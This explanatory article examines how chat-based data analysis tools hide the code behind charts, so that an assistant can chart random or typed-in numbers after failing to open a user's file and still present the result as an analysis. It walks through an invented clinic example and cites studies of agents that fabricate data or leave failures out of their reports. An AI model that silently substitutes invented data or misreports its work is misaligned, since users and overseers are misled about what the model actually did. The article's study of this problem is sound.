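# Hidden code and data origin in chat-based data analysis tools

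## How a chat assistant turns an uploaded file into a chart

Chat-based data analysis tools answer questions about a data file by writing code, running it, and returning charts and prose. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Mistral's Le Chat all work this way. The user uploads a spreadsheet and asks a question in ordinary English, such as which region sold most last year. Many users could not do the analysis themselves. OpenAI's *Improvements to data analysis in ChatGPT* (2024) presented the feature as a way to help beginners and save experts time. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs tells its staff and students in *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT* that they never need to write code themselves.

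A program that the user did not write produces the chart. The tool often hides this program until the user opens a link, panel or menu (collapsed code). A non-programmer, meaning a user who cannot read the code however well she knows the subject, has to judge the result by the chart and the accompanying text. That works well enough when the program takes its numbers from her file, but sometimes it does not, and the chart can look just as good.

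### From upload to answer

The service first copies the uploaded file into a sandbox, an isolated computer where the assistant's code runs. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the company's documentation for software developers, calls it a "fully sandboxed virtual machine", meaning a computer that exists in software and is isolated from other machines. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a similar arrangement with no internet access, where code can reach only the files in its own workspace. The isolation is for security, but it also means that if the user's file is missing from the sandbox, the code cannot fetch it from elsewhere.

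The language model runs outside the sandbox. It generates text, including code that it sends to the sandbox, and receives text back. It may not receive the whole file. According to UCCS, ChatGPT reads the first several rows at upload to get the column names, the data types and the general shape of the table. After that, most of the model's information about the file comes from what the code prints.

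Next the model writes the code, usually in the programming language Python, with the add-on libraries pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. The code can be as short as the single line in Mistral's *How do I use Code Interpreter to run Python code*, which groups revenue by region, adds it up and draws the bars. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT runs its code for some tasks in a "stateful" notebook, which runs a program piece by piece and keeps earlier results in memory. A follow-up question can therefore reuse a table from several questions ago. This is convenient, but one bad table can affect every later chart.

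Then the code runs. In Anthropic's system, each run returns the program's printed text, any error messages, a list of saved files, and a return code. A return code of zero stands for success, but it means only that the program finished without crashing. A program that averages the wrong column also returns zero. The execution log is the sequence of code run in the sandbox, with its outputs and errors. OpenAI's *Assistants Code Interpreter*, the documentation of an older service that OpenAI scheduled for closure in August 2026, includes a sample entry with code that adds 2 and 2 and the output, 4. Every attempt at an analysis adds an entry, including the attempts that failed.

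When the code fails, the model receives the error message and writes a new version. OpenAI advertises that the model "can keep rewriting and running that code until it succeeds". This is what the user wants when the error is a misspelt column name, but code can run without an error and still not do what the user asked. If the code failed because it could not open a file, the model can remove the error either by finding the file or by writing code that no longer tries to open it.

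Once the code has a table of results, it passes the numbers and labels to a plotting function. The function draws each number as a plotted value, such as the height of a bar, and adds the labels. It has no information about where the numbers came from, so it draws an average of real records and a random number in the same way. The program saves the chart as an image file, and the assistant places it in the conversation.

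The model writes the summary last, based on the question, the code, and the printed output in the conversation so far. Because the program does not produce this text, the figures in it may not come from the run, though they usually do. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the Earth sciences, records an answer that placed an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres" from the nearest coast, although the supplied data held no such distance. The figure was roughly right, but it came from the model's training, and the answer did not distinguish it from figures based on the data.

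### An invented example: waits.csv

In this fictional example, a clinic manager has a file called waits.csv with 1,800 rows, one for each patient visit. It covers three clinics, A, B and C, over twelve months, with 50 visits per clinic per month. Each row gives the clinic, the month and the minutes the patient waited. She uploads the file and asks for the average waiting time by clinic and month. The answer should be a chart of 36 averages. At clinic C the real average is 47 minutes.

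Here is code that does what she asked:

```python
import pandas as pd
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

visits = pd.read_csv("waits.csv")
table = visits.pivot_table(index="month", columns="clinic",
                           values="wait_minutes", aggfunc="mean")

table.plot(kind="bar")
plt.xlabel("Month")
plt.ylabel("Average wait (minutes)")
plt.legend(title="Clinic")
plt.savefig("waits.png")
```

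The two `import` lines load the table library and the chart library. The `read_csv` line opens the manager's file and puts its 1,800 rows into a table called `visits`. The `pivot_table` instruction sorts the visits into 36 groups, one for each clinic in each month, and calculates the mean wait in each group. `table.plot` draws one bar per group. The next three lines label the axes and add a key that matches colours to clinics, and the last line saves the picture.

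Now suppose that the `read_csv` line fails. The manager had left the conversation idle for a while, and the sandbox had expired along with its copy of the file, as happens after 20 unused minutes in OpenAI's service for developers. The error goes back to the model, and the model writes this instead:

```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

table = pd.DataFrame(np.random.normal(30, 5, size=(12, 3)),
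                     index=range(1, 13), columns=["A", "B", "C"])

table.plot(kind="bar")
plt.xlabel("Month")
plt.ylabel("Average wait (minutes)")
plt.legend(title="Clinic")
plt.savefig("waits.png")
```

The new `import` line loads numpy, a numerical library that can generate random numbers. `np.random.normal(30, 5, size=(12, 3))` draws 36 random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, so about 95 per cent of them fall between 20 and 40. `pd.DataFrame` arranges them in a table of twelve rows and three columns. `index` numbers the rows 1 to 12 for the months, and `columns` labels the columns with the clinic names, which the model could have taken from the rows it read at upload. From `table.plot` onwards, the two programs are identical.

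The execution log for this run has two entries. The first contains the original code and an error message, because no file called waits.csv exists. The second contains the new code and the saved image, with no error message, which counts as a success in the sandbox.

A bar at 47 would be 3.4 standard deviations above the mean of the random numbers, which happens about once in 3,000 draws. The chance that any of clinic C's twelve bars gets that high is around 1 in 250. Averaged over the year, the invented waits at clinic C will almost certainly be between 27 and 33 minutes, about the same as at the other two clinics. If the manager is deciding which clinic needs another nurse, the chart hides the reason to choose C.

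### Simulated data, and simulation that the user asked for

The 36 numbers in the second version are simulated data, which means values that a random generator produced or the model typed in, used in place of the user's data. Both kinds occur in practice.

*GenoMAS* (2025), a paper on AI agents that prepare genetic datasets for analysis, describes a case of the random kind that is close to the clinic example. An agent could not access the patient records in a study of atherosclerosis. Its next piece of code marked a random 40 per cent of the samples as having the disease and gave everyone a random sex and a random age between 40 and 80. The result passed an automatic check on the spread of values, and the system saved it as usable. The same thing happened with only one other dataset in *GenoMAS*, and both times the agent left a note that the data were synthetic. *From FAIR to AWARE* reports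 the same substitution after a failed download, with random numbers stored in variables whose names suggested genuine model output.

The typed-in kind is easier to overlook because the code contains no random generator. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier trials, in which one trial's figures were in image tables that the agent's tool could not read. The agent assumed a body weight gain of about 2,800 grams for the untreated group, wrote it into the script, and reported pooled effects with confidence intervals. This is a milder case than the clinic chart because some of the other inputs were genuine and the agent called the step a "reconstruction". *PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers, found that when their simulation code hit an error, agents repeatedly filled the output files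 with fixed values, simplified formulas or hand-fitted curves. The files had the right format, but the numbers in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

It is hard to say how often an ordinary user would encounter this. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools of four models, none of them ChatGPT, and between 6 and 26 per cent of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact.

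That count includes more than simulated data. In one of their runs, the agent received only half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750, although every dollar in its total came from the file. Filling in missing values is another borderline case. ChatGPT will do this if the user asks, and using the average of the remaining rows is a calculation on her data, but she would still want to know which bars depend on it.

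Simulation is often legitimate. The sample prompts in OpenAI's *Use ChatGPT for data analysis* (2025) include a forecast of next quarter's sales and a sensitivity analysis, which varies the assumptions behind a projection to see how much the result changes. A user who asks for next quarter's sales knows that the figures must come from a model, because those sales haven't happened yet. Researchers also use synthetic data on purpose, for instance to protect privacy or to fill out a medical dataset that has too few patients from some group. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) had ChatGPT produce convincing measurements from a quantum computing component that did not exist. ChatGPT did this by writing a Python script from textbook equations and adding noise on request. They worry about what happens when someone presents such data as the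 result of a real experiment.

Whether randomly generated data is misleading depends on what the user asked for and how the chart is presented, so the code alone is not enough to tell. If the manager had asked how waits might vary next year, a good answer could well contain the line `np.random.normal(30, 5, size=(12, 3))`, with 30 and 5 taken from her records. The same line would be misleading in a chart of last year's waits. A warning triggered by every random number generator would therefore also flag honest forecasts, and it would miss cases where the model had typed made-up numbers directly into the code.

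OpenAI advises users to review the generated code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result, and its *Analyzing data with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests verifying a couple of key numbers. The manager cannot review the code because she does not read Python, but verifying a number would work. If she opened waits.csv in a spreadsheet and averaged the 50 visits to clinic C in any one month, she would get about 47, while the bar in the chart is near 30. But she would be redoing a small part of the job she gave the assistant, and she would need a reason to do that when the chart has the right clinics, the right months and believable waits. What could she see in the answer, or one click away from it, that would show which version ran?

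## What the tools show, fold away and leave out

Whether the clinic manager can find out which version ran depends first on where her tool keeps the code. There are four possibilities:

- Shown by default. The code appears next to the answer, and she sees it without doing anything.
- Collapsed. The code is a link, panel or menu away.
- Available only on request. The interface has no link, panel or menu for the code, but she can type a message asking the assistant for it.
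- Absent. She has the chart, and no way to get from it to the code.

The same chart can pass through several of these states. Its code might be one click away in the conversation but missing from the picture the manager emails to her director.

When a user asks for the code, the assistant can copy the actual file out of the sandbox, or the model can write the code out again in its reply. A rewritten version will usually match what ran, since the code is still in the conversation, but it is ordinary model text, like the summary under a chart, so a match isn't guaranteed. Simon Willison, a programmer who has blogged about these tools since 2023, notes in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (2026) that ChatGPT might claim in its reply to have run a command, but that it can't fake the logs in the separate panel that lists its activity.

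### Tools that show the code before running it

Open Interpreter is an open-source program that does much the same job as ChatGPT's data analysis, but on the user's own computer. Willison's *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”* includes a November 2024 trial in which he asked it to find the largest files on his desktop. It displayed a block of Python, asked whether he wanted to run it, and listed the files after he agreed. MLJAR Studio, a desktop program for data work, also runs no code until the user has reviewed and accepted it, according to MLJAR's *ChatGPT for Advanced Data Analysis in Python notebook*, a vendor's account of its own product. The same account describes a screen with the assistant on the left and a Python notebook on the right.

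Open Interpreter asks for approval before running code because the code runs directly on the user's machine, where a bad command could delete files. Willison warns that a lot can go wrong if the user agrees without reading carefully, and he would prefer a sandbox. ChatGPT and Claude run code in one, which removes most of the danger to the user's computer and with it the main reason to stop and show the code. But a sandbox doesn't prevent a tool from charting random numbers. Open Interpreter would have shown the manager `np.random.normal` and asked for her approval before running it, though she might well have approved it.

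### ChatGPT from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released its version in 2023 as a plugin called Code Interpreter. According to Coursera, an online course company, OpenAI later renamed it Advanced Data Analysis and built it into the ordinary chat window, so reaching it no longer took extra steps. Willison dates the rename only to "some point" and calls it half-hearted. The new name probably mattered a little for the manager's problem. Someone who had switched on Code Interpreter at least knew that there was code. "Data analysis" better describes what most users want from the feature, but it doesn't indicate that there is a program to look for.

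In *Using ChatGPT for Data Science Analyses*, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2024), two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, tested the feature when users still had to turn it on. They gave it a table of house sales and asked for a correlation analysis. ChatGPT reported a correlation of 0.67 between price and floor area and explained at some length what correlations mean, but it did not state which of the several standard coefficients it had calculated. (Pearson's coefficient, for example, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's only compares rankings.) This was a much smaller omission than a missing data file, but the researchers still had to examine the function that ran in the background to find out that the coefficient was Pearson's.

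In May 2024 OpenAI added interactive tables and charts. Users could expand a table to full screen, hover over parts of a chart, change its colours and download it for a presentation. None of the new controls described in OpenAI's announcement opens the code.

The next large change was not announced. In January 2026 Willison found that ChatGPT's sandbox, which already ran Python, could now run Bash, the command language of Linux computers, and ten other languages. It could also install extra software packages, and ChatGPT had a tool for downloading files from the web into the sandbox. All of this worked in a free account, and he could find no documentation for it.

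Since the upgrade, the code behind a chart may no longer be a single Python program, and the data can come from more places. When Willison typed "Show me Los Angeles air quality over time for last 20 years" without uploading anything, ChatGPT found a spreadsheet of air quality statistics for American cities, downloaded it and began extracting the Los Angeles figures. A chart made that way depends on a file the user has never seen, rather than on her own data or simulated data, and she would want to know that too.

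He also writes that ChatGPT showed the code in an Activity sidebar at that point, in a detailed trace of the run that included the commands and their output. To open the sidebar, users had to click a line above the answer such as "Thought for 32s", which they could mistake for a timer and so miss the code.

Since then OpenAI has made charts more common in ordinary conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT gained interactive charts inside its answers on 8 June 2026, which it may include without being asked. On 7 October OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in the chat tab with Intelligent UI, a feature that lets ChatGPT choose between text, visuals and interactive elements such as calculators. GPT-6 can also begin answering while it is still using tools and add findings as they arrive. This spares the reader the wait, but she may read a conclusion before the relevant code has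 finished.

### ChatGPT Work and the spreadsheet sidebar

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 as an agent for longer tasks. It gathers material from connected apps and files and returns finished spreadsheets, slides and reports. It runs on the same software as Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers. In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, an outside analysis, Shlok (2026) describes the interface as "stripped of the evidence" that would reveal a coding agent underneath, such as controls for managing versions of code and displays of what changed between them. When Work runs on the user's own computer, he calls it essentially Codex without the traces that would "scare off a non-developer". Willison, writing the same month, calls the desktop version "a less intimidating skin on top of Codex".

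Work shows the user some of what it has done. OpenAI promises that she can follow its progress and approve important actions, and Shlok found a replayable timeline of the web pages the agent visited, which a non-programmer can understand. Shlok does not describe an equivalent for calculations. The scripts do exist, because the agent keeps each task's files in a separate working folder and returns to it when the user asks a follow-up question. She could probably get the code by asking for it, which would place Work in the on-request state, but this is an inference from how the folders work.

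According to Shlok, Greg Brockman of OpenAI has confirmed that Work and the ordinary chat mode will merge by the end of 2026. If the merged product takes its interface from Work, the code could be harder to see than it is in chat today. OpenAI has also extended Work towards business intelligence with the Data plugin of 10 September, which lets users ask business questions about connected data, build dashboards and use their team's own metric definitions. OpenAI's release note does not mention a way to see the database queries behind a dashboard.

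ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets, which became available worldwide in May 2026, works in a sidebar next to the spreadsheet and can build and edit the sheet itself. If it writes an average as a formula, the manager can click the cell and see which rows the formula covers, in a notation that many office workers already know. If it had typed in a number instead, she would see that the cell contains no formula. In either case, she learns more than she would by clicking on a bar in a chart image.

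### What ChatGPT offers now

The best-known route to the code in ordinary chat is a control called "View analysis". A Coursera article with references from April 2026 describes it as a button at the end of a response, with an option to copy the code. The UCCS guide, as it stood in July 2026, calls it a link that users can click at any time. It is unclear when OpenAI introduced it.

OpenAI's own help is vaguer. On its help page, OpenAI advises users to review the code but names no button or link for doing so, and the wording was the same in June and August 2026. If the answer depends on a particular method, OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to show or adjust it. The company gives similar advice on its training site, OpenAI Academy, on a page updated on 17 September, where it also warns that its videos might show an older interface.

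The University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide, as it stood in August, is more cautious than the Colorado one. It tells users to select View Analysis "when it appears in a response", and it uses "may" in places where the Colorado guide is definite, for instance about the table that appears on upload. Someone at Maine may have noticed that these features do not always appear, or may simply have been careful. The two guides are not independent evidence, since they match almost sentence for sentence, and one probably derives from the other or both from a common original.

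OpenAI's release notes from March to October 2026 do not mention removing "View analysis", but this is weak evidence that it is still there, because Willison complained in January that OpenAI had left a major upgrade out of its notes. Features also vary by plan, model and device, and both university guides describe ChatGPT Edu, the edition for universities.

The published documents therefore do not establish what a given user will find under a given chart. The code is most likely collapsed behind "View analysis" on some responses and behind the "Thought for" line on others. Some responses may have neither, in which case the user would have to ask for the code. Readers can check their own accounts in a minute by uploading a small file, asking for a chart and looking for either control.

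### Claude

In 2024, Anthropic gave Claude an "analysis tool" that ran JavaScript. In September 2025, it added a fuller feature, built around Bash, that can create and edit files.

Soon afterwards, in October 2025, Willison asked Claude to make a zip file of everything in one of its system folders, and Claude gave him the file to download. It contained Anthropic's instructions for handling PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, along with dozens of ready-made Python scripts. He remarks that Anthropic had made these visible, presumably on purpose, to users who know how to ask. A user ought to be able to get the script behind a chart the same way, which puts Claude's code at least in the on-request state. The user would get the original file, which is better evidence than a retyped copy. But the manager would have to know that there was a script and a folder before she could ask for them.

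Claude gained a new kind of chart in March 2026 (9to5Mac, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations*, the feature is on by default and Claude decides when a visual would help, although users can also ask for one. The charts appear inside the reply, whereas earlier visuals opened in a side panel, and they change or disappear as the conversation moves on. Anthropic means them as aids to understanding, such as a compound interest curve that the user can play with, and they don't need to last for that. But if the clinic manager had doubts about a bar an hour later, the chart might no longer be there to check.

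Claude's counterpart to ChatGPT Work is Cowork. Like Work, it can use a computer provided by the company or, through the desktop app, the user's own.

The table sets out where each tool stands, with uncertain entries marked as such.

| Tool | State in the conversation | Steps to the code | Setting that keeps it open | After a download or share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Collapsed, probably not on every response | Click "View analysis" or the "Thought for" line; otherwise ask | None listed on OpenAI's help page | Image or table values only; a shared link left out the activity trace in January 2026 |
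| ChatGPT Work | Probably on request | Ask for the scripts in the task's folder | Unclear | Readers of a shared Page cannot open the conversation |
| Claude | At least on request | Ask for the files as a download | Unclear | Unclear; inline charts can vanish even without leaving the conversation |
| Open Interpreter | Shown by default | None | Not needed | The session transcript includes the code |
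| MLJAR Studio | Shown by default | None | Not needed | The notebook holds the code; an image of a chart does not |

### Charts that leave the conversation

People usually move charts out of the chat and into a report, an email or a slide. ChatGPT's charts download as PNG files by default, and a PNG contains only the image. It doesn't include the code, a link to the conversation, or any caveat that the assistant wrote below the chart.

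Tables download as CSV files, which contain values but no record of how they were calculated. This can be worse than a picture, because someone can later upload the file as real data. Suppose the manager asks for the chart's figures as a table, downloads the 36 random waiting times and saves them in the clinic's shared folder as waits_by_month.csv. If a colleague uploads that file next quarter, the code for the new chart will read its numbers from the file. Even a programmer who checked that code would find nothing wrong with it, although the data was simulated.

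Shared versions of a conversation tend to leave out the evidence of how the answer was produced. When Willison shared his Los Angeles session, the public transcript did not include the trace of what ChatGPT had done, so he had to post a screenshot of it. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has had a Sources icon that shows which memories and past chats shaped a response, but OpenAI removes those sources from shared chats. Since August, Codex users have been able to share a read-only copy of a session, but the copy does not include the tool calls or the commands and their output. In ChatGPT Work, a user can put a chart on a shared Page, but its readers get no access to the private chat behind it.

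There are good reasons for this, since logs can contain file paths, passwords and personal data. OpenAI warns Codex users that sensitive material may remain in a shared copy even after automatic removal of known kinds of secrets. If the manager shared a full log of the real analysis, it might include patients' details. But a recipient without the log is at a disadvantage. The director who decides where the extra nurse goes was not there when the manager uploaded the file, and has even less information than the manager does.

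### The table that appears on upload

ChatGPT shows the user her own data in an interactive table, but it is easy to read too much into it. According to OpenAI's *Extracting Insights with ChatGPT Data Analysis*, ChatGPT creates this table automatically from an uploaded file, and the user can scroll through every row and column. UCCS advises users to wait for the table before asking their first question. OpenAI's 2024 announcement added that users could follow along as the table updates during the analysis, which strengthens the impression that later steps use the displayed rows.

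The table is good evidence that the file arrived and that ChatGPT could read it at that moment. A separate program draws any later chart and may not open the file, so the table is no evidence that the chart uses the file's data. In the clinic example, the sandbox had expired while the manager was away. Coursera puts ChatGPT's limit at 13 hours without activity, so she could scroll through her rows at 5 p.m. and get the random chart at 8 a.m. the next day. If the table is still higher up in the conversation, her real data and the invented chart appear on the same page with the same clinic names.

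ChatGPT Work has a subtler version of the problem. Shlok found that it keeps two copies of an uploaded file, one in the task's own folder and one in the Library, where users see their files. The copies do not synchronise, so if someone corrects the Library copy from another task, the first task goes on reading its old one. The manager could open the corrected file in the Library, see the right numbers, and still get a chart of the wrong ones. The data would not be simulated in this case, but looking at the file would mislead her in the same way.

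The uploaded table is still useful for checking the chart. Evkaya and de Carvalho caught a similar error by looking at the raw file. ChatGPT had described a chart of laptop prices as using a logarithmic scale, but the prices in the file were on the ordinary scale. In ChatGPT's table the manager can select cells and ask for their average, so she could check one month at clinic C without opening a spreadsheet program. But she would have to suspect the chart first, and the table is more likely to reassure her.

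### The case for folding the code away

Interface designers use the term "progressive disclosure" for showing the main thing first and keeping secondary detail available on demand. The print window on most computers, for example, shows the printer and the number of copies but puts paper type and margins behind a button marked "more settings". Most people never press the button, and the few who need it can find it.

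The argument applies well to code. The program that draws the manager's chart has ten lines, and she didn't ask for any of them. Real logs are longer and messier because they include everything that went wrong. In one test, Willison asked ChatGPT to install an amusing software package and show it off, and ChatGPT produced a cow made of text characters. The activity log recorded a first attempt at installation, a look at the resulting files, a missing folder, a second attempt, and a message about 41 added packages. Users would be right to complain if they had to scroll past all that to see the result.

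Code takes up room, and it can also put off readers who don't program. Shlok's remark about scaring off non-developers implies that some of them would take a screen of Python as a sign that the product was not for them. OpenAI aims its data analysis at "everyday employees" who want findings without calling on a specialist. A tool that drove those people away would leave many of them with no analysis, or with a worse one done by hand. Folding the code away inconveniences experts very little, since they know what "View analysis" is for. UCCS lists verifying the logic, learning from the approach and copying the code to run elsewhere as uses for the link, all for people who can read Python.

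This is a reasonable case, and it would be hard to defend showing every user every line, but not all of the code is "secondary". Progressive disclosure works when the hidden material matters less to most users than what is on the surface. Most of the manager's program sets labels, colours and file names, and she is better off without it. But the chart is about her clinics only if the program includes the line that opens waits.csv, so the presence of that line is about the most important fact in the answer. The tools fold it away with the rest because it is also Python code.

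Problems are also easier to notice in the print window than in the chart. A user who gets the wrong margins can see that they are wrong and look for the button. A chart of simulated data may give her no visible reason to check, and the link under it would have the same label as the link under a chart of real data.

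## Which parts of an answer reveal simulated data

The clinic manager has four places to look for signs that the random version of the program drew her chart: the chart itself, the text below it, the code, and the execution log. The case for worrying about these tools is an argument about those four places:

1. A plotting function draws real and invented numbers in the same way, so the chart gives nothing away.
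2. The assistant's text need not mention that invented numbers replaced the data.
3. The reliable trace of the replacement is in the code and the execution log.
4. The default view leaves out the code and the log.

Therefore a user who stays in the default view cannot tell simulated data from her own.

The fourth premise is about product design, and it holds for most answers in ordinary ChatGPT and Claude but not for Open Interpreter. The other three are about evidence. I think they are roughly right, except that premise 1 is too strong as worded and premise 3 has a gap that matters for anyone hoping to solve the problem by showing the code.

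### The chart

The manager's two possible charts can differ only in the 36 numbers. An average of twelve draws varies less than a single draw, so in the random version clinic C's average for the year has a standard deviation of 5/√12, or about 1.4 minutes. It falls within 2.8 minutes of 30 about 95 per cent of the time. The real average is 47, so clinic C looks about 17 minutes better than it is, on a chart with sensible axes, the right clinic names and all twelve months.

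The ranking of the clinics is also random. Each has a one in three chance of coming out slowest, usually by a minute or two. If clinic C came out slowest, the manager might think the chart confirmed her suspicion and conclude that the gap was too small to justify another nurse.

But invented numbers can be wrong in ways that a reader might notice, and her chances depend a lot on the particular chart.

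The user's best clue that data is simulated is what she already knows. If patients at clinic C have complained all year, a chart showing nearly identical results for three clinics should look odd to her. This clue works best for people who already know roughly what the answer is, and they need the chart least. The director, who has never sat in clinic C's waiting room, has nothing to compare the chart with.

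Impossible values can reveal simulated data when the model chooses poor settings for its random numbers. With a mean wait of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 5, a negative wait practically never happens. If the model had used a standard deviation of 15, at least one of the 36 bars would probably have fallen below zero, and anyone would notice a negative wait.

The manager had no known total to check the 36 average waits against. If she had asked for the number of visits instead, she could have added up the bars and compared the sum with the 1,800 visits in her file. Thirty-six random whole numbers scattered around 50 in the same way would add up to exactly 1,800 only about one time in 75.

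Simulated data may also lack the seasonal pattern of real data. Real waiting times often vary by season, because a bad winter affects all three clinics at once, but 36 independent random numbers have no such pattern. A statistician might notice this, but most readers would assume that the uneven bars show normal variation in waiting times. Charting averages also makes simulated data harder to spot, since averages of 50 visits tend to follow a bell curve even when the individual waits do not. Simulated data would be easier to detect in a chart of single visits, because real waits usually include a few very long ones, and receptionists tend to round to the nearest five minutes.

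She could also ask for the same chart again. If the program draws new random numbers, the bars will move by nearly six minutes on average, whereas last year's real averages should not move, so a changed chart is a strong warning. Simulated bars can also stay the same, because programmers often fix the random numbers in advance to make a run repeatable, or because the notebook reuses the first table, so an unchanged chart is only weak reassurance.

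*Data Dialogue with ChatGPT* (Low and Kalender, 2023) documents a statistical flaw in data that ChatGPT simulated for a first-year physics experiment. In the experiment, students hang masses from a spring, measure how far it stretches, and work out its stiffness from the slope of a graph. Low and Kalender uploaded the lab instructions and asked ChatGPT to pretend to be a human doing the experiment and to simulate realistic data. ChatGPT plotted the points with error bars, fitted a line and reported a stiffness of 52.12 ± 0.65 newtons per metre. In an earlier trial with simpler prompts, it had also written a lab report from its invented measurements.

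The flaw was that the simulated data were heteroscedastic, meaning the size of the scatter changed across the range. One way to get this pattern is to use a percentage error, which grows with the reading. In the simpler trial, ChatGPT gave its masses and times an uncertainty of 2 per cent, whereas a student with a ruler is off by about the same millimetre however far the spring has stretched. Low and Kalender think that novices may find the flaw difficult to spot. That sounds right, although they studied ChatGPT's answers rather than students.

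The researchers had asked for the simulation, so nobody was misled. The clinic manager may not be able to rely on the same clue, because it depended on how ChatGPT happened to generate the noise. A program that added the same amount of noise to every reading would not leave that clue. The manager's chart also has no fitted line or error bars to compare the scatter with.

### The text

The model can write a fluent account of a dataset that has little to do with what the dataset contains. The text under the chart may therefore not mention a problem with the data, though most users would expect it to.

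In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?* (2026), Kucharski tested Microsoft's Copilot on data that contained no differences between countries. He created 2,000 survey responses about emotions labelled "UK", added the same 2,000 labelled "US", and shuffled them. When he asked how the two countries differed, Copilot described differences in tone, intensity and wording style. He then repeated the test with 200 statements about career ambitions, each copied under five country names. This time a keyword count was correctly identical for every country, but Copilot then offered a more detailed analysis in which Italians were three times as likely as the British to want a career in the arts.

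Unlike in the clinic's case, the file was there and the keyword count was correct, but the text that followed did not reflect them. Kucharski used the default Copilot that comes with a Microsoft 365 Business account. He reports that some "thinking" models, which reason at more length before answering, do spot the duplication, typically by running Python to count the responses. Counting would not help much with real survey answers, since people rarely use identical words.

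Bluffbench, a test from the data analysis software company Posit, checks for a similar weakness. The model draws a chart and then has to describe it. In the "baseline" condition, the columns have generic names, to check that the model can read a chart at all. In the "intuitive" condition, the data don't follow the pattern that the names suggest. For example, exam scores stay flat as study hours rise and then jump sharply above 20 hours, where a model might expect a gradual climb. In the harshest condition, "mocked", Posit secretly alters a well-known dataset that the model will have seen in training, so that the chart contradicts what the model remembers.

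In November 2025, the best models available correctly described about 10 per cent of mocked charts, compared with 67 to 85 per cent of baseline charts. Extra thinking time barely helped. When Posit forced the model to begin its answer with the correct description, the rest of the answer contradicted it.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 67 per cent on the mocked charts in May 2026 and Claude Fable 5 about 73 per cent in June, with uniformly high scores on the other two conditions. The company expects models to saturate the test soon, but cautions that a human data scientist would score close to 100 per cent. It also notes that the test is a single clean request, whereas real sessions can run to hundreds of turns, and that even the best models still miss surprising patterns in long, messy sessions. It adds that newer models may have seen the test in training.

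This part of the problem may be going away for surprising patterns in real data, but I don't think better scores on bluffbench would help the clinic manager much. The test measures what happens when a chart conflicts with the model's expectations, and simulated data come from those expectations. The model chose 30 minutes because that is a believable wait, so nothing in the chart would conflict with what it expected. A model with a perfect score would look at the invented bars and accurately report that they show waits of around half an hour at all three clinics.

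What the manager needs is for the text to mention that the file could not be opened. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested almost exactly this. They gave agents built on eleven models a set of 200 tasks with deliberate obstacles, such as a file-reading tool that returned only errors. Their definition is a compact statement of the manager's problem. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the full record of what the agent did, and *R* the final report. A function Φ gives 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. The researchers count an answer as deceptive when

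Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

Since Φ is either 0 or 1, the inequality holds only when the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure. The definition does not require intent to deceive, and it assumes the user sees *R* but never *τ*.

When the agents could not open the file, the share of answers that admitted no failure ranged from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2. These figures cover models from 2025 in situations built to fail, so they show how often answers leave out a failure, not how often failures occur. GPT-5 judged the answers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents, points out that evidence of this kind rests almost entirely on expert review or a single model's verdict, and that no study its authors know of has checked such verdicts claim by claim against blinded human labels. I would not rely on the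 exact percentages, but Premise 2 needs only the weaker claim that the text can omit the substitution, which is clear.

### When the assistant does mention it

Models often disclose that they have simulated data, as the agent did in both of the *GenoMAS* cases. Guo and colleagues count a simulation as honest if the agent mentions it anywhere, even as a hint inside the invented file. A model can also reveal a simulation by accident. In the physics study, ChatGPT remarked that its result agreed with "the true value used to generate the data", which would not exist if the data had been measured from a real spring.

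*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a more encouraging case, in which agents carried out two research projects and wrote them up. The researchers then read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data. This finding is less useful to someone who has only the finished papers, because the researchers needed the full record to check that the papers were honest.

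Suppose the clinic assistant had written below the chart that it could not open waits.csv and had used example values instead. If the manager read the note, she would upload the file again and lose five minutes. If she missed it, she might go on to ask for a line chart or which clinic was slowest, and the program would answer from the example values still in memory. The model might repeat the note, which would still be in the conversation, but it would not have to. The downloaded PNG would not include the note, and if she copied the text into an email, she would probably copy only the sentence with the figures.

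There is little direct evidence on how long such notes last in a chat, but automated research systems can lose them within a single run, as happened in *GenoMAS*. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports a clearer example from a study of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that carry out machine-learning research and write the paper. The study reached the news in May 2026, when Shah presented it at a conference on research integrity. According to the opening of *Science*'s story, reprinted by Library Learning Space (2026), the misbehaviour took a lot of sleuthing to track down.

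Luo and colleagues discovered the invented data while testing whether the systems would train on the test answers. They gave each system sequences of coloured shapes, with a hidden rule that labelled each sequence "accept" or "reject". They then flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in the test data. A method that had not trained on the test answers should not score much above 80 or 70 per cent respectively, so a higher score would suggest that the system had. They ran each system 20 times and found no training on the answers.

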